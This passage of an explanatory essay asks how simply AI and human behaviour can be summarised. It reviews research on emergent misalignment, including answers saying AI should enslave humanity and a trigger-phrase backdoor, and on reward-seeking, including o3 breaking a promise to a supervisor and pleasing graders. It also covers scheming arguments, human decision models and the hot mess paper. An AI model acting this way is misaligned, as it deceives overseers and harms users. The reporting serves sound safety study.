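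The argument also has a strange implication. If training selects only for simplicity and reward, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, provided that this was the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith is sceptical, partly because training changes a model step by step, starting from what is already there.

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that a network need not have a separate part that stores its goal. In their view, saying that a network has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour, and that pattern may come from many learned habits that serve different ends in different situations. If so, training could not swap the goal for a simpler one while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and only the complexity of the whole network could matter.

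This seems to defeat the argument in Hubinger's form, but it leaves open whether the simplest networks that do well tend to behave *as if* they had a simple goal. Chess gives some reason to doubt that they do. Perfect play can be specified by a short goal and a short program, but the program takes far too long for a network to run between moves. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each output, so it has to store a great deal of information instead. A policy with a very short description can therefore be very complicated for a network to learn.

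### A narrow fault that spreads

Experiments on language models give more direct evidence about the dispositions that training produces. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things. On eight open-ended questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, such as recommending harmful acts or saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

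Two comparisons help to explain why training on flawed code can make a model broadly misaligned. In one, the assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. In the other, the training examples had flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and good code otherwise. That model seemed normal unless the phrase appeared. So training can produce a conditional disposition when the examples cover both cases, and an observer who had never seen the phrase would have summarised the model wrongly.

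The effect is easy to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner (not the Turner who studied power-seeking), Anna Soligo and colleagues, describes models trained on examples of harmful advice on narrow subjects such as medicine. These models gave answers that made sense 99% of the time, up from 67% in earlier work with small models. The effect appeared in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier experiments had used 32 billion.

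A tiny change to the network was also enough to make a model broadly misaligned. The change was a single *rank-1 adapter*, which changes a table of parameters by adding the product of two lists of numbers, one for the rows and one for the columns. For a table with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, training adjusts 19,000 numbers instead of 70 million. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in one specific area and also found misalignment in other areas.

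Anyone can understand the pattern "It was trained on one bad thing and became bad in general". But a survey of experts, conducted before Betley and colleagues published the result, showed that it was highly unexpected.

We also can't predict much about particular answers from the pattern. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these questions, so that one fact described it without error. If we know only that a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers are misaligned, we need about 0.72 bits per answer to record which ones. The model therefore became harder to summarise on these questions.

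Some of what looks like noise has a cause inside the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied a lot from question to question. They recorded a model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. So part of the pattern was already there, but people needed another program to read it.

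### Why the broad fault is easier to learn

A model that gives bad medical advice could have learned either the rule "give bad advice" or the rule "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". The second rule is longer because it adds a condition. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether it is also harder for a network to learn.

They first had to produce a model with only the narrow fault. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work well, since the model tended to become either bad at everything or good at everything. They succeeded by adding a penalty whenever the model's answers on other subjects drifted away from those of the original model. This proved that the network could represent the narrow rule. They then compared the two solutions in several ways:

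- **Efficiency:** for a change to the parameters of a given size, the broad solution fitted the bad medical advice better.
- **Stability:** when the researchers added random noise to the parameters, the broad solution's fit suffered less. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow solution drifted towards the broad one.
- **Influence:** the broad solution had a larger effect on how the model predicted ordinary text, which suggests that it uses a distinction the model had already found important.

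The efficiency result is the most striking, because one would expect a rule made for medical advice to fit medical advice at least as well. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit misalignment outside the training subject by training one model on one narrow subject with 29 schedules for the size of the training steps. None of the runs fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They varied only these schedules, though, and Soligo and colleagues showed with their penalty that other changes to training can work.

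Two papers give reasons for caution about how general and lasting the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and at first found that a few good examples made a misaligned model behave well again. Most of this quick recovery turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured amount of misalignment changes a good deal when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has become less capable. It therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful data set with a harmless one of the same sort. It leaves open why the misalignment spreads.

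Good behaviour can spread in much the same way. OpenAI rewarded a model for beneficial traits and found that it improved on dozens of tests of deception, harmful advice and other faults, even when the training covered only one subject. Models trained this way were also harder to push towards harmful behaviour.

### Does training select a character?

One explanation for this spread is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A language model first learns by predicting a huge amount of human writing, and to do this well it has to predict what many kinds of people would write. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic developed this idea as the *persona selection model*, in which later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, and each new example is evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who slips a security flaw into a beginner's code is probably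 malicious, whereas someone who writes the same code for a security class is probably a teacher. This would explain why Betley's two sets of flawed code had such different effects.

It would also explain why the broad fault is simple for the network. Describing a convincing villain from scratch would take a long time, but the model has already learned about villains. If it can play a million characters, 20 bits are enough to pick one out. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that a goal only has to refer to a concept the model already has. This may also be why a model trained on flawed code came to act like a film villain instead of pursuing a goal such as maximising hydrogen.

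Researchers have found some traces of such characters inside models. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it was acting out a trait, such as being evil or flattering the user, with its activity when it wasn't. They called the average difference a *persona vector*. When fine-tuning moved a model farther along one of these vectors, the model showed more of the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes an "evil persona" feature that is strongly active in misaligned models. But *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

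A short word for a character, such as "villain", is an unusually good summary of a network's behaviour for people, because they learned what villains are like largely from the same stories as the network. There would be no reason to expect such a word to fit a network that learned without human writing, as AlphaZero learned chess.

But "it is playing a character" has some of the weakness of Yudkowsky's witch, because after the fact we can find a character to fit almost any mixture of good and bad answers. The explanation is useful only when someone predicts which character a set of examples will bring out, as researchers began to do with persona vectors. Even the correct character doesn't describe most answers if it appears in only a fifth of them.

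### Does training select the pursuit of reward?

After a language model has learned from text, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a *grader* (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. One rival summary of the resulting model is that it does whatever it believes the grader will reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that this is simple because one goal applies everywhere, which gives training many chances to reinforce it. The same is true of a schemer's goal, but a schemer also needs the thought "I should please the grader only while it helps my long-term plan". That extra reasoning might fade if the model never uses it in training.

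A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why training on many kinds of task might favour reward-seeking. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each round of training increases the weight of a behaviour by

κη × π × Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the average, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. So a behaviour spreads faster if it is already common and if it pays well. The report compares predictions based on these two factors with results from 318 training runs, and finds them more accurate than predictions based only on how common a behaviour was at the start.

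Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts at every task. Each task also has its own trick, which the model uses in 10% of its attempts at that task, and both raise the score by the same amount. With only one task, training at first reinforces the trick ten times as fast as reasoning about the grader. If the same amount of training is spread over 100 tasks, each trick applies to only a hundredth of the attempts, so training reinforces reasoning about the grader ten times as fast as any one trick. The rates are equal at ten tasks, or at 100 if reasoning about the grader starts out ten times rarer.

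This arithmetic assumes that practice on one task strengthens reward-seeking on all the others, which may not be true. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, however rare it was at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring why some traits become more common. They want such measurements to give researchers a common way to compare and test arguments about why this happens, most of which have so far been qualitative.

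Reward-seeking is hard to test for because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that aims to please the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do its job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learns the reverse. The researchers don't put these claims in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise them as a test.

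In one experiment, the model promises a supervisor it won't use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The first two columns of figures show how often each version broke its promise. The last two show how many bits an observer would need to record each choice, given equal numbers of runs with each belief.

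| Version | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Bits if the belief is unknown | Bits if the belief is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Knowing what the model believed about the grader barely shortened the record of the early version's behaviour, but it halved the record for the late version. In this setting, more training made "it does what it thinks the grader rewards" a much better summary of the model's behaviour. The late version sometimes followed the grader in absurd ways. For example, it answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

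To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to flatter either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. The original model's choices of coding style shifted by 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader supposedly liked, and the cheating version's shifted by 86 points. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

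Reward-seeking may not grow in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Differences in the models or in the amount and variety of their training could explain this. The arithmetic above would lead us to expect some such differences, but nobody has tested which of them matters.

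Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a particular kind of situation. The same model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its training. To predict a model's choice from the summary "it does what the grader rewards", an observer must also know what the model believes, which is the problem Bellot and colleagues raised. The late version of o3 was predictable largely because the researchers had supplied the belief themselves. When a model believes that no grader is present, an observer cannot use the summary to predict what it will do.

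## How well do simple models predict what people do?

A summary may predict an agent badly because the summary is poor or because the available information doesn't allow better predictions. Researchers can best tell these explanations apart when the agents are people, because they have records of millions of human choices, including many in which different people faced exactly the same decision.

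### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting share prices from past returns, but very poor for predicting the Earth's movements. They therefore measure a theory's *completeness*, the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that the theory achieves:

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

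They estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table, which predicts the average answer that other people gave to the same question. With enough data, no rule that uses only the question can do better, because such a rule must make the same prediction for everyone.

In their first test, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries by stating the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each one. The naive guess is the lottery's average payout, which has a mean squared error of 103.81. The lookup table's error is 65.58, so the largest possible improvement is 38.23. A simple version of expected utility theory has an error of 99.67, an improvement of 4.14, so its completeness is 4.14/38.23, or 11%. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, has an error of 67.38, an improvement of 36.43, so its completeness is 95%.

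Prospect theory does so much better mainly because it allows for the way people distort probabilities. With the settings that best fit these students, it treats a 5% chance as if it were about 10%, and a 95% chance as if it were about 70%. The theory has four adjustable numbers, yet it does almost as well as a table with 50 entries.

A nearly complete theory can still predict individuals badly. Prospect theory's error is about two thirds of the naive error, mostly because different people gave different answers to the same question. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how they had valued five of the lotteries, the lowest possible error fell to about 55. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, again came close to it.

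Fudenberg and colleagues applied the same measure to two other tasks.

| Task | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move in a game, no option always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move in a game, one option much better on average | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
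| Last of eight made-up coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the games, two players each choose one of three options at the same time. Suppose your first option pays 40, 10 or 70 depending on what the other player does, your second pays 20, 80 or 0, and your third pays 30, 100 or 60. The averages are 40, 33 and 63, so the theory predicts that you will choose the third. The full theory allows for players who consider their opponents' thinking, but in all of these games it makes the same prediction as the rule "choose the option with the best average". This rule captures nearly all of the predictable variation when one option is much better on average, but misses about a third of it in the broader set of games.

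For the coin flips, people made up sequences meant to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The best published theory assumes that people avoid streaks and is only 14% complete. A table with eight entries, one for each possible number of heads so far, is 59% complete, so a short summary did much better than the published theories. But even the full table of 128 sequences predicts only slightly better than chance. Its predictions typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points, which saves less than 0.02 bits per flip.

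### Theories that fit almost anything

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. To test for this, Fudenberg and Liang (2020), in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, fitted theories to randomly generated behaviour. They measured each theory's *restrictiveness* by how badly it fitted this behaviour, from 0 if it fitted everything to 1 if it did no better than the naive guess. A version of prospect theory that was 91% complete on real choices had a restrictiveness of only 0.25. Because it fits even random behaviour fairly well, its success with real people is weaker evidence that it describes them correctly.

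A rule for games did much better on this test. Fudenberg and Liang trained a machine-learning system to predict people's moves, then looked at 14 games where it was right and the "best average" rule was wrong. In each, people tended to choose an option with an average payoff almost as high but less variation. When they added one adjustable number to the rule for dislike of risk, it predicted at least as well as the machine-learning system. The new rule fits real people well, and its restrictiveness of 0.91 means that it fits random behaviour badly.

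They then used an algorithm to design games in which the rule was likely to fail, and people did depart from it in those games. Someone who looks for exceptions to a good summary can often find them, as with the attacks on KataGo.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, measures a theory's flexibility in units of message length, much as in two-part coding. He compares expected utility with a theory in which people distort probabilities but value money in proportion to its amount. Both have two adjustable numbers, but in an experiment with 50 lotteries expected utility has about 2.7 bits of flexibility and the other theory has about 7.4, because it can fit a wider range of behaviour. When Cueva reanalysed data from the lottery study that Fudenberg and colleagues had used, simpler models of distorted probabilities did better than richer versions of prospect theory.

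A theory can predict better than chance and still fail by this standard. In an experiment on cooperation, Cueva scored theories that specify only which patterns of choice are possible. The best of them predicted better than chance but made the record longer. Versions that also assigned probabilities to the choices shortened it.

### Ten thousand gambles

Fifty lotteries with two outcomes each may be an unusually easy test. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much larger dataset, with over 240,000 human judgments on more than 13,000 problems. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

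The researchers used neural networks to fit each theory instead of relying on the formulas that economists had proposed. For expected utility, they used a network to find the best possible curve relating money to its value. For prospect theory, they also used it to find the best curve for distorting probabilities. They then trained a network with no theory built in, which could use any information about both gambles.

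The table shows how often each model picked the gamble that most people chose. The last column gives each model's completeness, calculated from these figures with coin-tossing as the naive guess and the unconstrained network as the best possible predictor.

| Model | Majority choice predicted | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, best curve | 81.41% | 90% |
| Prospect theory, best curves | 82.33% | 93% |
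| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 98% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% | 100% |

Expected utility looks far better here than in the Zurich study, partly because coin-tossing is a much easier baseline to beat than the average payout. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other well-known theories, and none did better than prospect theory.

The unconstrained network did better mainly because it could take context into account. In the classic theories, a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. Peterson and colleagues found that people's view of a gamble depends substantially on the alternative, especially its possible payoffs.

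The *mixture of theories* is an attempt to put this into a readable form. It has two curves for the value of money, one of which gives losses more weight than gains, and two for probability, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model predicts a fixed chance that people will choose the worse one. Otherwise, it blends the curves in proportions that depend on both gambles.

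A person can understand all four curves, but two neural networks set the proportions, which nobody could do by hand. Peterson and colleagues could identify which features mattered most, such as the largest and smallest payoffs. So a theory that fits on a page achieves most of the predictive accuracy, but the last few percentage points require a model that people can only partly understand.

They also found that theories devised by people usually beat the machine-learning models when there were only as many problems as in earlier studies, and lost when there were more. They suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because researchers had too little data to support more complicated ones. We would expect this, since a longer rule needs data on more choices before its better predictions make up for its added length. But some of the complexity may come from this dataset and not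 from people in general. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* describes a later study of this problem.

### Centaur

Prospect theory doesn't predict how people learn, remember or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all of these with one model. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices, and wrote each person's session out as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

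Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen in training. It predicted choices better than the specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. On average, recording each choice would take about 0.63 bits using Centaur's predictions, compared with 0.81 using the specialised models and 0.84 using the original Llama. The comparison may favour Centaur somewhat, because the specialised models used the same settings for everyone, whereas Centaur could adjust to each person's earlier choices.

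Centaur also did well in some new experiments. In one, people chose repeatedly between three options with unknown rewards, while the most similar experiment in the training data had two options. Centaur needed 0.61 bits to record each choice. A specialised model with settings from the two-option experiment needed 1.41 bits, hardly better than the 1.58 bits needed when all three options are treated as equally likely.

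Centaur predicts people's choices well, but it is a very long description of their behaviour. Fine-tuning added about 105 million parameters, 0.15% as many as Llama has, and writing them out at 16 bits each takes 1.7 billion bits. The whole record of 10.7 million choices would take only 107 million bits, even at a generous ten bits per choice. A more efficient encoding could leave out the added parameters, for example by having the receiver repeat the training as the choices arrive, but a person couldn't use that either.

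In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models on the experiments used to train Centaur and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur. Making the models larger hardly helped, and they all seemed to reach a ceiling at around three quarters of a bit per choice. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all, as the lookup table does in the work on completeness. They warn that the ceiling may come from the training method. In experiments unlike the training data, however, larger models were still clearly better.

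### Does predicting people explain them?

Critics of Centaur doubt that we can learn much about the mind from it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nobody had tested the model severely, that it lacks basic human limits, and that predicting behaviour successfully isn't the same as explaining it. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently.

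Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, make a similar argument with an experiment. They gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks, without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If very different systems can produce a similar fit, the fit can't show that any of them works as a person does.

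Other critics suspected that Centaur had learned shortcuts, such as continuing the pattern of a person's earlier choices, because it kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or everything except those choices. Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models by keeping the layout of each session but hiding what people saw and the feedback they received. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and performed below chance. So these models do use the content of the experiments, at least in the 32 tested. Oh and Gobet still agree that such models "are not theories of cognition".

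The digits are a problem even for someone who only wants to predict what a person will do next, because a model without human limits will make wrong predictions wherever those limits determine what people do. The choices in its training data won't always show where the limits matter.

### Rules of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks people often decide using *fast and frugal heuristics*, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. The best known is *take-the-best*. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, you might ask which has a team in the top football league. If only one does, you choose that city and stop. If both or neither do, you go to the next most reliable clue.

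Gigerenzer and his colleagues showed in the 1990s that take-the-best can predict new cases about as well as statistical methods that weigh every clue. Like Simon's ant, a person using such a rule can rely on the structure of the surroundings instead of elaborate calculation. But this result doesn't show whether people actually use such rules.

An experiment by Binz and colleagues provides some evidence on this. People chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, approved of each. If only the most reliable expert approves of product A and only the two least reliable approve of product B, take-the-best selects A, while counting approvals selects B.

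Binz and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of people's choices. The explanation was that people count approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule beat the three in the original study, including take-the-best, but scored much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of its two heuristics, counting approvals and following the most reliable expert, the score improved to 71.7.

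In this experiment, a one- or two-sentence rule did as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. But Binz and colleagues revised the rule after looking at its mistakes, and fewer than 100 people took part, so a test on new people would be more convincing. Oh and Gobet describe another project, in which language models wrote short, readable programs that matched or beat Centaur. A large model may therefore be most useful for finding what a short theory has missed.

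### Compressed policies

People may also simplify their behaviour because acting differently in every situation takes effort. Researchers measure how simple behaviour is by its *policy complexity*, which is how many bits of information about the situation can be learned from a person's actions. Suppose four situations are equally common and each has a different best action. Always taking the best action has a policy complexity of 2 bits. Using one action for the first two situations and another for the rest has a complexity of 1 bit, and always taking the same action has a complexity of 0 bits.

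*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that people rely on compressed policies. This would explain why people tend to repeat an action that no longer suits the situation and to run several actions together as a single unit.

But low policy complexity doesn't guarantee a short description. The earlier agent that checks twenty facts and follows no pattern takes about a million bits to describe, yet its policy complexity is at most 1 bit because it has only two actions. Findings about compressed policies therefore show that people treat many situations alike, but not whether an observer can briefly describe which ones.

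### Are skilled people easier to predict?

Skill should make people more predictable when one option is clearly best. If a chess beginner picks at random from 30 legal moves, recording each choice takes 4.9 bits. If only one move wins, and a strong player nearly always finds it, recording the strong player's choice takes almost no bits. But when five moves are equally good, skill doesn't determine which one the player will choose, and recording the choice takes up to 2.3 bits.

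In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a set of neural networks, called Maia, on amateur chess games from Lichess. Each network learned to predict the moves of players at one level of strength. It was most accurate for players near that level, and predicted about half of their moves correctly. An ordinary chess engine, which looks for the best move, matched the moves of strong amateurs more often than those of weak ones.

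The rule "they play the best move" becomes a better summary as players improve. But networks trained on weaker players' games could still predict many of their moves, including typical mistakes. At least among amateurs, skill seems to have more effect on which summary works than on how predictable people are.

Saanum and colleagues rewarded a simulated walker for simple sequences of actions as well as for walking, and its movements became easier to compress as it learned. Because simplicity was itself rewarded, this doesn't show that skill alone makes behaviour simpler. Walking also repeats the same few movements, whereas a chess player keeps meeting new positions. To predict a strong player's moves from the rule "they play the best move", a person first has to find the best move, which for most people means running a chess engine.

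## Does the behaviour of AI models become more orderly as they improve?

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He called this the *hot mess theory of intelligence*. People are the smartest animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals and undermine their own plans. If AI systems develop in the same way, a very capable one should be more likely to cause accidents than to relentlessly pursue a single bad goal.

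Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, which Sohl-Dickstein described in several ways, including how well a single fixed goal could explain the behaviour. In every category, entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

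This survey is weak evidence because it measures only the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood that term differently. Sohl-Dickstein, who called the survey a pilot, also pointed out that smart creatures may look incoherent only because we understand less of what they do.

### Consistent and scattered errors

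Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced opinions with measurements. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and compared its results with the intended one. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the intended one. *Variance* measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The paper defines *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10:

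| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 or 10, equally often | 7 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

The model that always answers 7 makes the same error every time, as a system with a bad goal might. The model that alternates between 7 and 13 is just as wrong, but its errors have no consistent direction.

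For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test in a share p of the attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence for that test is therefore p, the pass rate. This means that rare failures always count as incoherent. For example, if a model fails a test one time in ten, its incoherence on that test is 0.9.

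The measure is still informative when we combine many tests. Suppose one model passes nine tests every time and always fails the tenth, while another passes each of the ten tests 80% of the time. The first has an incoherence of 0 and the second has 0.8. After watching the first model, we can summarise all its later failures by naming one test. Recording the second model's results takes about 0.72 bits per test on every attempt.

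Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Mostly, the models made at least 30 attempts at each question.

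On every kind of task, the models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were clearly more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, which means they improved faster at identifying the right point than at moving towards it reliably.

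Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, so the remaining errors are more consistent. If the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 9, incoherence (the variance's share of the total error) is 0.9 for a single answer and 0.5 for an average of nine. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

### What critics made of it

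In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper doesn't use "incoherence" to mean what most people mean by it. Under the paper's definition, a model that almost never errs can be almost perfectly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks that, contrary to the paper's claim, its evidence leans towards larger models being less incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with model size on four of the five groups of questions.

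In the discussion under RobertM's essay, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and that the accompanying blog post was sloppy in parts. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes an "inconsistent relationship" between it and intelligence. But the author said the finding about longer tasks was extremely robust. He also thought scattered errors would be reassuring even in a very capable system, because a system that pursued a wrong aim on one occasion would be less likely to pursue the same aim on the next.

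*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation with longer reasoning but doubts that it reveals anything about the models. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make more answers look plausible, so longer reasoning would lead to more varied answers whoever was doing it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies.

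Hägele and colleagues state the most important limit themselves. Their tasks have clear right answers, and they don't think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing on those tasks. If training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong thing more reliably. The research also dates from summer 2025, and the models it covers are far behind today's best.

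### Preferences that fit a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable models were more orderly in their choices between possible outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, to allow for models that tend to pick whichever option comes first.

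If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, like the apple, banana and carrot in the money pump example. The actual share fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest ones.

The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

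Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The more capable a model was, the better these utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

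A ranking like this can be much shorter than a list of the choices it summarises. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so listing the preferred option in each pair takes 124,750 bits. A complete ranking takes only about 3,800. If the ranking matches 94% of the choices, marking the exceptions takes about 41,000 more bits, which brings the total to just over a third of the full list.

### Preferences that move with the question

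Later studies found that many of these preferences depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison but let the model express no preference, and GPT-4o then valued lives from different countries equally. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose a particular option 4.3% of the time with one wording and 68.8% of the time with the other.

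How strongly a model prefers one outcome to another can also depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. So a model that values a life in one place as much as two in another might value it as much as five, or less than one, when it is writing something else. When the models ranked countries in a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings most between tasks and the small Llama 3.1 8B changed them least, so in this respect the more capable model was harder to summarise.

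Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a stricter test. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should like a better version at least as much. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference never dipped as the outcome improved. On average this happened in only 59.5% of cases. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, size didn't reliably help, but letting the model reason first did:

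| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
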